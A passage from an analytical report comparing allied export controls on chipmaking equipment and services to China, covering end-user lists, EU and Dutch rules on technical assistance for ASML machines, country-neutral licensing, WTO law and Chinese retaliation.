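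European governments could try to cover the commercial factory through the part of Article 4 on weapons of mass destruction, as BIS did with its rule on US persons. That provision applies to goods that "may be intended", even in part, for use "in connection with" such weapons, so it would probably cover a factory that supplies a nuclear weapons laboratory. If a factory sells only to phone companies, a court reviewing whether the measure was proportionate, as *Leifer* requires, would probably want evidence of a link to weapons.

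### What Japan's End User List does

A government can avoid these questions about use by restricting exports to the factory's owner by name. CSIS says that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all have the authority to restrict exports to particular buyers, but that their powers are narrower than those behind the US Entity List.

METI publishes an End User List of foreign organisations that it suspects of involvement with weapons. A listing does not ban sales, but under the rules on weapons of mass destruction, a company selling unlisted goods to a listed buyer needs a licence unless the goods clearly will not contribute to such weapons. The exporter therefore has to justify going without a licence, whereas the government normally has to justify requiring one for unlisted goods. A supplier of office furniture could easily do this, but a supplier of precision machine parts might not be able to.

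This is much weaker than a typical entry on the US Entity List, which can require a licence for every item subject to US regulations, however harmless its use. METI's grounds for listing are also narrower. CSIS found that its list contained only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military end-uses. In the US, BIS can list chipmakers without any such link.

METI would therefore need evidence of weapons work before it could list the owner of the phone-chip factory. Even then, the valve's supplier could argue that a part for a phone-chip line clearly has nothing to do with weapons.

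### Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC

Taiwan added Huawei, SMIC (China's largest chipmaker) and some of their subsidiaries to its entity list on 10 June 2025 (Nusca, *Taiwan moves to restrict China tech*, 2025). Its Ministry of Economic Affairs confirmed the listing on 15 June (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan adds Huawei, SMIC to export control list*, 2025). The listing made the CSIS finding that no ally had publicly placed end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies out of date within three months.

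Taiwanese companies now need government approval to export any product to the listed companies, according to The Star's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei, SMIC to export control list* (2025). The requirement does not depend on how the buyer will use the product. If SMIC owned the phone-chip factory, a Taiwanese supplier would need approval to send it the valve, although a Japanese supplier probably would not. The Taiwanese supplier would also need approval to send a part to one of SMIC's older production lines, which the US end-use rule does not cover. If an unlisted Chinese company owned the factory, Taiwan's list would not affect the sale.

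Huawei and SMIC were among the 601 names that Taiwan added in this update. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025) put the new total at 10,844 entities and individuals, including the Taliban and al-Qaeda. The government said that it added the names to protect national security and prevent weapons proliferation, and that it drew mainly on lists kept by the UN Security Council and friendly countries. Taiwan already copies most of its list of goods from the EU, and it seems to take many of the names on its list of buyers from other governments too.

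The listing probably changed little for Taiwan's most advanced chips, because US rules already kept TSMC from supplying Huawei. It matters more for goods outside US jurisdiction, such as a Taiwanese valve with no American parts. It also gives Taiwan a control of its own that would remain in force if the United States relaxed its rules.

### Why the EU has to use sanctions

The Dual-Use Regulation has no list of restricted buyers. According to CSIS, the EU and its member states therefore have to use sanctions to restrict sales to a particular company.

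EU sanctions begin with a Council decision on foreign policy under Article 29 of the Treaty on European Union. The EU then adopts a regulation that binds companies directly. Article 31 normally requires the Council's decision to be unanimous, although a government can abstain without blocking it. A single government could therefore keep SMIC off a sanctions list, even if the other 26 were ready to stop supplying the company.

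The usual form of sanction against a company is also much harsher than a licence requirement. The EU freezes the company's assets, and nobody may supply it with money or "economic resources", which include most goods. This would be a drastic way to control SMIC's supply of valves. According to the BAFA guide, the supply ban normally extends to companies in which the sanctioned company holds more than 50%, unless the supplier can show that the goods will not benefit the sanctioned company. The EU already applies, therefore, an ownership rule similar to the one that BIS has suspended.

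The EU has used a milder measure against Russia. Annex IV of its 2014 sanctions regulation names buyers that face special restrictions on dual-use goods but do not necessarily have their assets frozen. The EU has since added companies in China and Hong Kong to this annex for supporting Russia's military industry. It could do the same to Chinese chipmakers under a similar measure, but it would still need a unanimous decision and a foreign policy reason.

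A member state might be able to act without waiting for the others. Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation allows national controls for reasons of public security, and a control list is only one kind of measure possible under it. Italy and Lithuania already limit some of their national controls by destination or border crossing. A government could argue that it may also limit a control by buyer, for example by requiring a licence for specified types of spare part when the customer is SMIC. It could use similar wording to restrict parts for advanced-node production, much as the US rule does.

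This argument is untested. Article 3(2) refers to "certain dual-use items", so a measure that covered everything a company bought would be easier to challenge than one that listed specific parts. If the argument is correct, though, the lack of European buyer lists may be due as much to how governments have used Article 9 as to what it allows.

### Front companies

Critics of buyer lists argue that a listed company can buy through someone else. CSIS cites the period before October 2022, when the United States blocked sales of leading chips to customers openly tied to the Chinese military but allowed sales to commercial companies. Shell companies bought the chips and passed them on. BIS responded with controls that covered the whole of China, and CSIS expects the same diversion under allied controls that lack similar coverage.

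More recently, chips made by TSMC reportedly reached Huawei through Sophgo. Even if Huawei had already been on Taiwan's list, the listing alone would not have stopped the sale, because the customer on TSMC's order was Sophgo. The owners of a front company can also set up a new one as soon as a government lists the old one.

This objection is strong for chips, which are small, valuable and easy to resell, but weaker for large chipmaking machines. A front company can sign the contract for a lithography machine, but the manufacturer's engineers usually install and service it, so they see which factory it is in. A listed chipmaker cannot easily move or rename a factory that employs thousands of people.

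Listing a company also makes it harder for suppliers to claim ignorance. Before Taiwan listed SMIC, a Taiwanese supplier had less reason to ask whether a trading company was buying on SMIC's behalf. Now a delivery address at an SMIC plant is an obvious warning. A government can strengthen this effect by adding a catch-all for indirect sales to its buyer list. The British guidance describes a company that sends survey equipment to a distributor in a country under no embargo. The distributor could install the equipment there on a ship for an embargoed country's navy, so the government can require a licence for the sale even though the distributor is on no list.

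The valves remain difficult to control because a trading company can order a box of them for several customers, no engineer has to travel with them, and the supplier may never learn which factories received them.

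## Controls on repair, advice and technical knowledge

Chinese chip factories need services as well as spare parts from their foreign suppliers. China has about 343 of ASML's immersion DUV lithography machines, according to Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026). The machines need regular calibration, repairs and software updates, so a government that has stopped new sales can still limit what existing machines produce by restricting these services.

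ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to do preventive maintenance, calibrate the tools and replace worn parts. Some experts believe that the most advanced tools would stop working within a year without this support.

ChinaTalk itself doubts that a ban would stop the factories. Most of the field engineers are Chinese people hired in China, who could do the same work for the factories directly. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has also argued that other technicians could take over, and that a ban would push China to build its own repair services. ASML has a commercial reason to argue this, but its local hiring supports his first point.

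A ban on parts and software would probably hurt Chinese factories more than a ban on visits by engineers, because parts are harder to replace than engineers. For example, the laser in a DUV machine wears out, and the new one usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply a substitute.

### Four ways to support a machine

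Suppose an ASML machine in a Chinese factory breaks down. ASML could do any of these things:

- ship a replacement part
- send a software update
- send an engineer from the Netherlands to repair it
- advise the factory's staff by phone or video

Under the EU Dual-Use Regulation, shipping a part and sending software are both exports. Repair work by a visiting engineer is "technical assistance", which the regulation defines as any technical support related to repair, development, manufacture, assembly, testing or maintenance. This includes training and advice, in person or by phone.

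Remote advice can be both an export and technical assistance, because the definition of an export includes describing technology over the phone. General engineering skill does not count as technology in this sense. If an ASML engineer in the Netherlands reads a controlled repair procedure over the phone to a technician at a factory in Shanghai, or emails the manual there, that is an export of technology. If the engineer explains the same procedure face to face in the factory, it is only technical assistance, and much weaker rules apply.

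### Article 8 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation

Article 8 requires a licence for technical assistance related to an item on the common EU list, Annex I, if the authority has informed the provider that the item is or may be intended for one of the uses that trigger the Article 4 catch-all. These uses include work on weapons of mass destruction. A provider that already knows of such a use must notify the authority, as under the catch-all.

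The article applies to people and companies that provide help from the EU, and to those resident or established in the EU that provide it elsewhere. It also covers help they give to a foreign resident who is visiting the EU. *List of potential situations* gives universities the example of a visiting researcher who helps a laboratory back home by videoconference. The article doesn't cover a Chinese engineer who lives in Shanghai and works for ASML's Chinese subsidiary, unless the help comes from the EU.

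Article 8 also exempts the minimum help needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item "for which an export authorisation has been issued". If ASML sold a machine under a licence, it can normally repair the machine without another licence under this article. The exemption does not cover machines that ASML shipped before they needed a licence, and it probably does not cover upgrades that go beyond repair.

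Member states can extend Article 8 to unlisted items, or to providers that only suspect a use of concern. Neither option lets them add new uses of concern, such as making advanced commercial chips.

### The Dutch Strategic Services Act

The Dutch Strategic Services Act covers technical assistance, brokering, and the transfer of software or technology by non-physical means, such as email, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2011), the government's explanation of the bill to parliament. Physical shipments of parts fall under the Strategic Goods Decree.

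For technical assistance connected with weapons of mass destruction, the Dutch *Wet strategische diensten* (Wettenbank, 2024) is stricter than Article 8 of the EU regulation. Article 3 of the Act bans such assistance whether or not the government has warned the provider, although the minister can grant exemptions and the exceptions in Article 8 also apply. The ban applies to Dutch citizens and residents abroad, so a Dutch engineer could be prosecuted in the Netherlands for providing such assistance in China.

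For ordinary chip production, the Dutch government relies on its control list. The 2023 regulation on chipmaking equipment covered software and technology as well as machines, but its only legal basis was the Strategic Goods Decree. In the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2024), the government told parliament that the decree dealt with physical exports, so it was legally cleaner to put the power over electronic transfers in the Act. It added that the change would let the authorities act against companies that ignored a licence requirement for such transfers. This suggests that a prosecution before then might have failed.

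The Dutch parliament changed the law in December 2024. The text published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, lets the minister restrict transfers of unlisted software and technology for reasons of public security or human rights. The rules on chipmaking equipment have also been based on this power since 1 April 2025, according to the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2025).

The current Dutch list, in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), covers a good deal of what ASML needs to support its older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines:

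- parts and accessories specially designed for them
- software specially designed for their use
- technology required for their use, a term that in export control law includes maintenance and repair
- equipment that raises the number of wafers they process per hour by at least 1%

Technology for using ASML's NXT:2000i and later models may no longer be controlled since the machines moved from the Dutch list to the EU list in November 2025. The old Dutch entry covered this technology, but it became part of entry 3E001 on the EU list, which has traditionally covered only technology for developing or producing equipment. The Dutch government wrote that the move did not change the range of controlled products, so it apparently believes the technology is still covered. If the government is wrong, ASML would need a licence to email repair instructions for an older machine but not for a newer one.

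None of these rules covers an engineer's labour, and the Netherlands might not be able to add such a control by itself. According to the recitals of the Dual-Use Regulation, cross-border technical assistance falls under EU competence, and member states can use Article 9 to adopt national measures only on exports of items. A general ban on repairing chipmaking machines in China would probably need an amendment to the Regulation or EU sanctions. The EU's sanctions on Russia already prohibit technical assistance related to dual-use goods, but similar sanctions on China would require unanimity.

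### Japan's Article 25

Article 25 of Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act covers listed technology provided abroad by any means, so a Japanese engineer may need permission to explain a controlled procedure in a Chinese factory as well as to email it. Japanese law is broader than EU law in this respect. An engineer who replaces a worn part without passing on any controlled information would probably not need permission.

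The three laws cover the four ways of supporting a machine as follows:

| | EU Article 8 | Dutch law | Japan's Article 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping a part | Not covered | Covered by the Strategic Goods Decree if specially designed for a listed machine | Not covered, but Article 48 covers listed parts |
| Sending software | Not covered | Covered if listed | Covered if listed |
| Sending an engineer | Covered only for the uses in Article 4 | Covered only for the uses in Article 4 | Covered if the engineer passes on listed technology |
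| Giving advice remotely | Covered only for the uses in Article 4 | Covered for those uses, or if the advice contains listed technology | Covered if the advice contains listed technology |

### What the Netherlands has done about ASML

In April 2024 the United States was pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing some of its machines in China (Fortune, 2024). That August, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would impose limits. Bloomberg's anonymous sources expected the government not to renew ASML's licences to maintain its best DUV machines and supply parts for them. The licences were due to expire at the end of the year.

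The government publicly confirmed only that ASML needed licences. In September 2024 the foreign ministry told Reuters that the requirement covered spare parts and software updates for now-restricted machines that ASML had already sold to Chinese customers (Sterling). The machines included the two older models that the Netherlands had just added to its list.

The general notes to the EU list, which also apply to the Dutch one, exempt the minimum software and technology needed to operate and repair a machine whose export was authorised. A machine sold before the controls began had no such authorisation, so ASML needs a licence to update that machine's software.

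The minister expected the September 2024 extension to lead to nine licences at first and then five a year, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). These numbers are low given how many machines are in China, which suggests that one licence can cover many shipments.

The Netherlands seems to have kept granting licences. ChinaTalk reported in 2026 that the Netherlands and Japan still allowed their companies to service equipment in Chinese factories, even equipment they would no longer allow the companies to sell. American toolmakers are not allowed to do this work at factories known to make advanced chips.

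In June 2026 trade minister Sjoerdsma restated the policy behind these decisions, telling parliament that the government judges each application on its merits and that export control is not an export ban (Sjoerdsma (2026), in *Antwoord van minister Sjoerdsma*). He also objected to a US bill that would restrict servicing by allied companies. In November he told parliament that the bill's restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

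The Dutch government could therefore disrupt much of ASML's support for restricted machines by refusing licences for parts and software. Judith Huismans of the research institute RAND Europe has suggested going further, with broad restrictions on chipmaking parts. The trade magazine Bits&Chips objected that the government lacks the staff and expertise to check every component of a lithography machine. This is a good argument against requiring licences for ordinary screws and seals, but a weaker one against refusing them for specially designed parts already on the list.

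### Whether help with advanced chips is help with weapons

CSIS argues that allies could restrict services more widely under the laws they already have. The argument has three steps:

1. Allied governments can already restrict services linked to weapons of mass destruction.
2. Since October 2022 the United States has treated support for advanced chip production in China as possible support for such weapons.
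3. Allies could read their own laws in the same way.

The first two steps are accurate, but the third depends on the wording of each law. Article 8 uses the same test as the catch-all, so it would probably cover ASML's machines in a factory that supplies a nuclear weapons laboratory. The requirement to inform the provider would not be a serious obstacle, because the Dutch government would need to notify only one company.

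The argument is much weaker for factories with no known link to weapons. BIS relied on what support for chip production "could involve", while the test in Article 8 is what the lithography machine may be intended for. The possibility that a chip could one day end up in a weapons computer is little evidence of what a factory making phone chips intends to do with its machines.

The American reading would also be hard to confine to services. Article 8 takes its list of uses from Article 4, so if advanced chip production counted as a weapons-related use for repairs, it would also count for exports of unlisted goods. A Dutch company that knew its valves were going to an advanced Chinese chip factory would then have to notify the authorities of each sale. The government might welcome this power, but adopting it would be a far larger change than restricting ASML's engineers.

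The reading would also be hard to confine to China. TSMC in Taiwan made the processors for El Capitan, a supercomputer that the US government uses to simulate nuclear weapons. Article 8 exempts help given in certain partner countries, but Taiwan is not one of them. If making chips for such a computer counted as work on nuclear weapons, the Dutch ban on assistance would apply to some repairs at TSMC unless the minister granted an exemption.

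Breaking that ban is a crime, which limits how broadly the government can interpret it. People must be able to foresee what the criminal law forbids, and a Dutch engineer could not tell from the text that repairing a machine for making phone chips would count as help with nuclear weapons. The government could reduce this problem by announcing its new interpretation in advance, but a court would not have to accept it, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 8 means.

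Even if the Netherlands fully adopted the American reading, the exemption for necessary repairs would let ASML send engineers to fix machines it had exported under a licence.

CSIS is right that allies have unused authority over services, but much of that authority lies in their control lists. The Netherlands and Japan can list a machine's parts, software and repair technology without first linking the machine to weapons of mass destruction. Reinterpreting the rules on weapons of mass destruction would add the most authority over engineers' labour, but the legal argument for doing so is also weakest there.

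### South Korea's industrial technology act

Some governments also protect technical knowledge through laws outside export control. South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology is meant to keep valuable Korean technology from foreign competitors. The government designates "national core technologies", including several for making memory chips. A company needs approval to transfer one of these abroad if the state helped fund the research. Otherwise, it must notify the government before the transfer, which the government can stop.

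The act does not require a link to weapons, so it can cover a production recipe for ordinary memory chips, which Article 8 would not normally reach. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body quoted by CSIS, South Korea has used the act "on numerous occasions" to stop transfers to China that would have harmed Korean companies' competitiveness.

The act protects designated technology, so it does not clearly cover an engineer who uses general skills to repair a machine. Because its purpose is economic, it can also lead to different decisions than a security control would. For example, letting Samsung send a process to its own factory in Xi'an may help a Korean company even though it also increases chip production in China.

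### Taiwan's rules on technology, travel and investment

Taiwan uses several laws to limit help for China's chip industry. Under amendments passed in 2022, its National Security Act punishes people who steal or disclose trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for the benefit of China or other foreign powers. The government's first list, published in December 2023, contained 22 technologies, including processes for making chips of 14 nanometres or less.

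Taiwan's law on relations with mainland China also requires people who work on core technologies with substantial government funding to get approval before travelling to China. This requirement can continue for up to three years after they leave the job. Companies need approval to invest in China or enter technical cooperation there, and Chinese companies need permission to do business in Taiwan.

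These rules cover some activities that allied export controls miss. For example, an engineer might need approval to visit a Chinese factory even if the visit involved no controlled machine or document. But most of the rules apply only to a specific event, such as a trip, an investment or the disclosure of a secret.

### The Bitmain case

Bitmain, a Beijing company best known for chips that mine cryptocurrency, used Taiwanese engineers without most of these events taking place. In March 2021, prosecutors in New Taipei accused it of secretly setting up two companies in Taiwan to recruit engineers for work on AI chips. They said it had hired more than 100 people over about three years. The engineers could stay in Taiwan and send their work to Bitmain electronically.

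A travel rule would not have stopped the engineers, because they did not need to go to China. The investment rules did not cover the case either, because the money was coming into Taiwan. Today's law on core technologies would apply if an engineer passed on a former employer's trade secret, but not if the engineer only used years of experience to design something new. Taiwan's export controls could cover the electronic transfer of listed technology, but officials would first have to learn of the transfer and show that the design matched an entry on the control list.

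Prosecutors relied instead on the rule that Chinese companies need permission to operate in Taiwan. Breaking the rule carried a maximum prison sentence of one year at the time, which Taiwan raised to three years in 2022. The rule worked because Bitmain had set up local companies that investigators could find. It would be harder to enforce against a Chinese company that had no office in Taiwan and hired engineers directly over the internet.

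A control based on the engineer's nationality or residence could close part of this gap, as the US persons rule does for Americans who support advanced chip production in China. But Bitmain designs chips and has other companies manufacture them, so a Taiwanese version of that rule might not cover its engineers unless it also included design work.

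## Rules that apply to all countries and rules that name China

In October 2022, BIS extended its end-use and US persons rules to the production of advanced-node chips in China. Most allied controls name no country, and governments call them country-neutral. A Dutch or Japanese exporter needs some form of licence for a listed machine whether the buyer is in China, India or Brazil, and officials consider the destination when they decide on the application.

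Controls that name a country vary in how strict they are. For example, China's Announcement No. 46 of December 2024 names the United States. Officials must in principle refuse exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to US buyers, which amounts to a presumption of denial. For graphite, they only have to check the user and the use more strictly. In November 2025, China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) suspended both provisions until 27 November 2026 in its *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025).

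### One machine and two buyers

Suppose a Japanese company makes a cleaning tool that is on METI's 2023 list. It receives one order from a memory-chip plant in South Korea and another from a processor plant in China, and needs permission for both sales.

The sale to South Korea is simple because South Korea is among the 42 destinations with an easier procedure. The South Korean government expected the restrictions to have little effect on its companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Strengthens Semiconductor Equipment Export Restrictions*.

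The Chinese sale needs an individual licence, so the result depends on how METI treats such applications:

| Licensing policy | South Korean plant | Chinese plant |
|---|---|---|
| Approve unless there is evidence of a link to weapons | Approved | Usually approved, after a wait |
| Judge each sale by its risk of military use | Approved | Depends on the plant's owners and customers |
| Presumption of denial for China | Approved | Refused, with rare exceptions |

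The control list entry is the same in all three cases. METI could change its policy without amending the list, and the company might learn of the change only when it received an answer.

If the rule named only China, the South Korean sale would need no licence. The Chinese sale would still depend on the licensing policy.

An export control list entry that names no country requires ASML to get a licence to sell an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019. ASML sells the same machines to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea. Its immersion DUV machines are also on a country-neutral list, but the Netherlands only partly restricts their sale to China, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*.

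The strictness of the Dutch policy is hard to judge from outside. The Legal 500's *The Overuse of Unilateral Export Controls* calls the 2023 rule a "de facto export prohibition" on sales of certain advanced equipment to China. In April 2026 the chairman of a US congressional committee complained of a "major loophole", because ASML reportedly planned to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year (Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026)). Both descriptions could be accurate if they refer to different machines.

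### What the Dutch, Japanese and German governments say

The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) describes the 2023 Dutch rule, like the country's export control policy in general, as "country-neutral". In Eppink and Schreinemacher (2023), *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21)*, a member of parliament asked the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, why her letter announcing the rule had not named China. She replied that officials weigh the product, its possible uses, the end user and the destination. He also asked whether a clear dividing line would be better than case-by-case decisions, and she answered that the risk of undesirable use differs between sales, even to the same country.

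Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, took a similar position in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). He said the controls covered all regions, so the government did "not have any particular country in mind". He added that they were not an export ban and that companies could export if there was no risk of military use. His position corresponds to the middle row of the table.

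These statements accurately describe the legal texts but probably not the governments' motives. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* suggests that both governments avoided naming China to make retaliation less likely. Both announcements also came about two months after the reported deal with the United States.

German officials told CSIS that their export control system applies to all countries in principle, and that targeting one country requires sanctions, which need the agreement of every EU government. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament in June 2026 that country-neutrality follows from the EU Dual-Use Regulation.

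The EU Dual-Use Regulation does not clearly require national controls to cover every destination. Article 9 does not say they must, and Italy already limits one of its controls to four countries. The Regulation itself treats destinations differently, for example by providing general authorisations for exports to close partners.

Germany makes similar distinctions. Its officials told CSIS that EU members and other allies are effectively exempt from its national controls. European governments are therefore willing to name friendly countries in their rules, and their refusal to name China seems to be more a policy choice than a legal requirement.

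Japan's Cabinet has even clearer power to write a rule for China alone, because Article 48 of the country's trade act covers exports to particular regions.

### Taiwan's exception for 12 types of equipment

Taiwan's rules name China, but only for some goods. A 2022 version of a Taiwanese government notice lists mainland China as a restricted area, alongside Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. For China, the restriction covers only 12 types of equipment for making chips on silicon wafers. The notice treats other strategic goods sent to China like goods sent to an unrestricted destination. CSIS described the same arrangement in March 2025.

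The IEA's *Strategic High-tech Commodities*, a page from the International Energy Agency, gives the 12 types in English:

- lithography equipment
- photoresist coaters, developers and strippers, which apply, develop and remove the light-sensitive layer used in lithography
- etchers, deposition equipment and ion implanters
- rapid thermal processors and chemical mechanical polishers
- cleaning equipment and dryers
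- electron microscopes

Restricted status also affects goods that only pass through Taiwan. Under the notice, a company needs prior permission to send controlled goods to a restricted area through a Taiwanese port, bonded warehouse or free-trade zone. If a Japanese etcher on Taiwan's control list stopped in Taiwan on its way to China, the shipper would need Taiwan's permission as well as Japan's. The shipper would not need this transit permission for a listed measuring instrument outside the 12 types.

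The 12 types do not include finished chips. In June 2026, Taiwan was considering controls on AI chip sales to all customers in China (The Straits Times, *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China to align*, 2026). At the time, Taiwan did not treat unauthorised exports of these chips to China as a crime (Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, 2026).

### What trade law allows

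China and all the governments compared here belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Three articles of its main treaty on goods, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), limit export controls:

| Article | Requirement | A licence rule that names China | A country-neutral licence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | If one country gets an advantage in export procedures, all WTO members must get it | Probably a breach, because sales elsewhere need no licence | Probably a breach if friendly countries get an easier procedure |
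| XI | Members may not restrict exports except through duties, taxes or other charges | A breach if officials refuse licences | A breach if officials refuse licences |
| XIII | A restriction on exports to one member must apply similarly to exports to all others | Probably a breach | Arguably no breach if every application faces the same test |

Wording a rule to apply to all countries helps defend it mainly under Article XIII of the GATT, and much less under Article XI, which expressly covers restrictions made through export licences. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled against Japan over its supervision of chip exports, and treated licensing delays of up to three months as a restriction in themselves.

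Article I is also a problem for Japan, because Japan's simpler procedure for friendly countries is an advantage that China does not receive. In a 2000 dispute over car imports into Canada, the WTO's Appellate Body held that the article covers discrimination in practice as well as in a rule's wording.

Allied governments would therefore probably need to rely on the security exception in Article XXI, whether or not their rules name China. It allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", but only in certain circumstances. These include trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment, and times of "war or other emergency in international relations".

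The United States argues that each government alone decides whether the security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected this view in 2019, in a dispute over Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that panels can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure has a plausible connection to the security interest. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine counted as an emergency. In December 2022, other panels rejected the US security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no such emergency.

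If the Netherlands blocked the sale of a machine to a Chinese factory that supplies the army, the military supply part of Article XXI would fit well. Blocking sales to every factory in China would be harder to defend, since many make chips only for phones and cars. The Dutch government could argue that civilian factories indirectly supply the military, or that relations with China amount to an emergency. The second argument would be difficult to make while the Netherlands still sells China a large amount of chipmaking equipment. Taiwan could make it much more convincingly, because it faces military pressure from China.

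Two disputes could have tested these arguments on chip-related export controls, but neither has settled them.

In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of three groups of chipmaking chemicals, and it later removed South Korea from its list of trusted partners. South Korea complained to the WTO that September. The WTO set up a panel in 2020, but the panel never ruled. On 16 March 2023 Japan announced that it would ease the controls (Global Trade Alert's *METI announces easing of export controls for three semiconductor materials*), and South Korea withdrew its complaint that month. The dispute therefore left open whether a government can lawfully move one country from an easy licensing procedure to a strict one.

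China challenged the US chip controls at the WTO in December 2022. In its request for consultations, quoted by CSIS, China called them "discriminatory and disguised trade restrictions". Consultations only require the two sides to talk. China did not request a panel in the next two years, so the case produced no ruling in that time.

US allies may face more legal risk than the United States does. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing, as the United States did with the steel and aluminium rulings. But China, the EU and Japan have joined an arrangement that sends appeals between its members to arbitrators. If China won a case against the EU over Dutch licence refusals, the EU could not block the ruling this way.

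### How China has retaliated

China has objected to allied controls even when they did not name China. In May 2023, its commerce ministry called Japan's equipment controls an abuse and urged Japan to drop them immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Takes Issue With Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023). China's ambassador to the Netherlands had warned in March that the Dutch measures would "not be without consequences".

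China has since taken several measures that affect allies, though not all were responses to chip controls:

| Date | Chinese measure | Who it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Announced licences for exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips, from 1 August | Buyers in all countries |
| July 2025 | Blacklisted eight defence contractors | Taiwan |
| 4 October 2025 | Blocked exports of chips from the Chinese operations of Nexperia | A Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, and its customers |
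| 6 January 2026 | Banned dual-use exports that would strengthen Japan's military | Japan |
| 24 February 2026 | Placed 20 organisations, including Subaru and TDK, on a list for stricter checks | Japan |

China announced its gallium and germanium controls three days after the Dutch government published its equipment rule. Neither rule named a country. The timing suggests a connection, but the United States and Japan were also possible targets.

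The connection is clearer for Taiwan. WorldECR's *Taiwan adds 279 entities to export control list targeting arms proliferation* describes the blacklisting as China's response to Taiwan listing Huawei and SMIC in June 2025. However, Taiwan's political dispute with China makes its case a poor guide to how China would treat the Netherlands or Japan.

The other measures had different causes. China blocked Nexperia's exports in a dispute about corporate control, after the Dutch government took powers over the company's decisions. The January 2026 ban followed the Japanese prime minister's remarks about defending Taiwan and what Mondaq's *China Imposes Escalated Export Controls on Dual-Use Items to Japan* calls "heightened geopolitical tensions". China said it issued the February list because it could not verify who would use the goods, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Commerce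 adopted export control concern list*. Exporters cannot use general licences to supply the organisations on that list.

These measures still show what China could do if an ally's chip controls provoked it. Nexperia's simple chips are used in cars around the world, so the ban threatened carmakers that had no part in the dispute.

China has also issued a decree against foreign laws that apply outside their own territory. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that it allows countermeasures and a list of foreign organisations and people who help enforce such laws. In August 2026 China's justice ministry used the decree against the EU over its investigation of the online retailer JD.com, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities. An ally's own licensing system should carry less risk under this decree than the Foreign Direct Product Rule. If ASML refused a Chinese order because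 the Dutch government had denied it an export licence, it would be obeying its own country's law on goods leaving that country.

### Whether allies should name China

Governments have a practical reason to control sales to China as a whole, because front companies defeated the narrower US rules before October 2022. A country-wide rule covers these companies without requiring officials to find out who controls each buyer.

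However, a rule that covers only China makes it easier for Chinese buyers to get controlled technology through another country. A trading company in Malaysia could order a machine without a licence and then send it to China. Under a country-neutral rule, the exporter would need a licence for the Malaysian sale too, and officials could refuse it if they suspected diversion. A government can address both problems by requiring licences for all destinations and applying a presumption of denial to China.

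A published policy would also let toolmakers predict whether a sale would be approved before they spent months on an order, and let the United States check whether its allies were refusing the same sales. The proposed US MATCH Act is meant to achieve this kind of alignment through country-wide controls with a presumption of denial. Sjoerdsma contrasts these controls with the Dutch case-by-case approach.

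The main cost of restricting exports to China is lost sales. China provided 33% of ASML's revenue in 2025, and the company expected about 20% in 2026, according to a parliamentary question in Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma (2026), *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*. Around half of Japan's sales of chipmaking equipment went to China in the first three quarters of 2024, according to CSIS. Companies lose sales because officials refuse licences, so a strict country-neutral rule would cost them as much as one that named China.

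A rule that applies to all countries carries less risk of retaliation and legal challenge than one that names China. It gives China less reason to respond publicly, and gives the government that adopts it a better argument under Article XIII of the GATT. The present Dutch rule on lithography machines names no country, but the Netherlands can get most of the benefit of a China-wide ban by refusing licences under it, because there are few such machines and officials can examine each sale.

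The case for a policy that covers a whole country is stronger for finished AI chips, because they are easier to resell. Even for these chips, Taiwan could require licences for every destination and publish a presumption of denial for China.

An unpublished policy of refusing export licenses is harder for partners to rely on. If the Netherlands began approving more DUV sales, US officials might not find out until ASML shipped the machines.

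## Why allied controls rarely follow goods abroad

The Dutch government can stop ASML from shipping a lithography machine to China. But if a Taiwanese chipmaker uses an ASML machine to make processors for a Chinese customer, it needs no Dutch licence to sell them. It may need an American one, because the Foreign Direct Product Rule covers many goods that foreign companies make with US equipment.

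### When a state may regulate conduct abroad

Under international law, a state needs a genuine connection to the conduct it regulates. These are the main grounds relevant to trade:

| Ground | Connection to the state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The conduct takes place there | A licence for a machine leaving Rotterdam |
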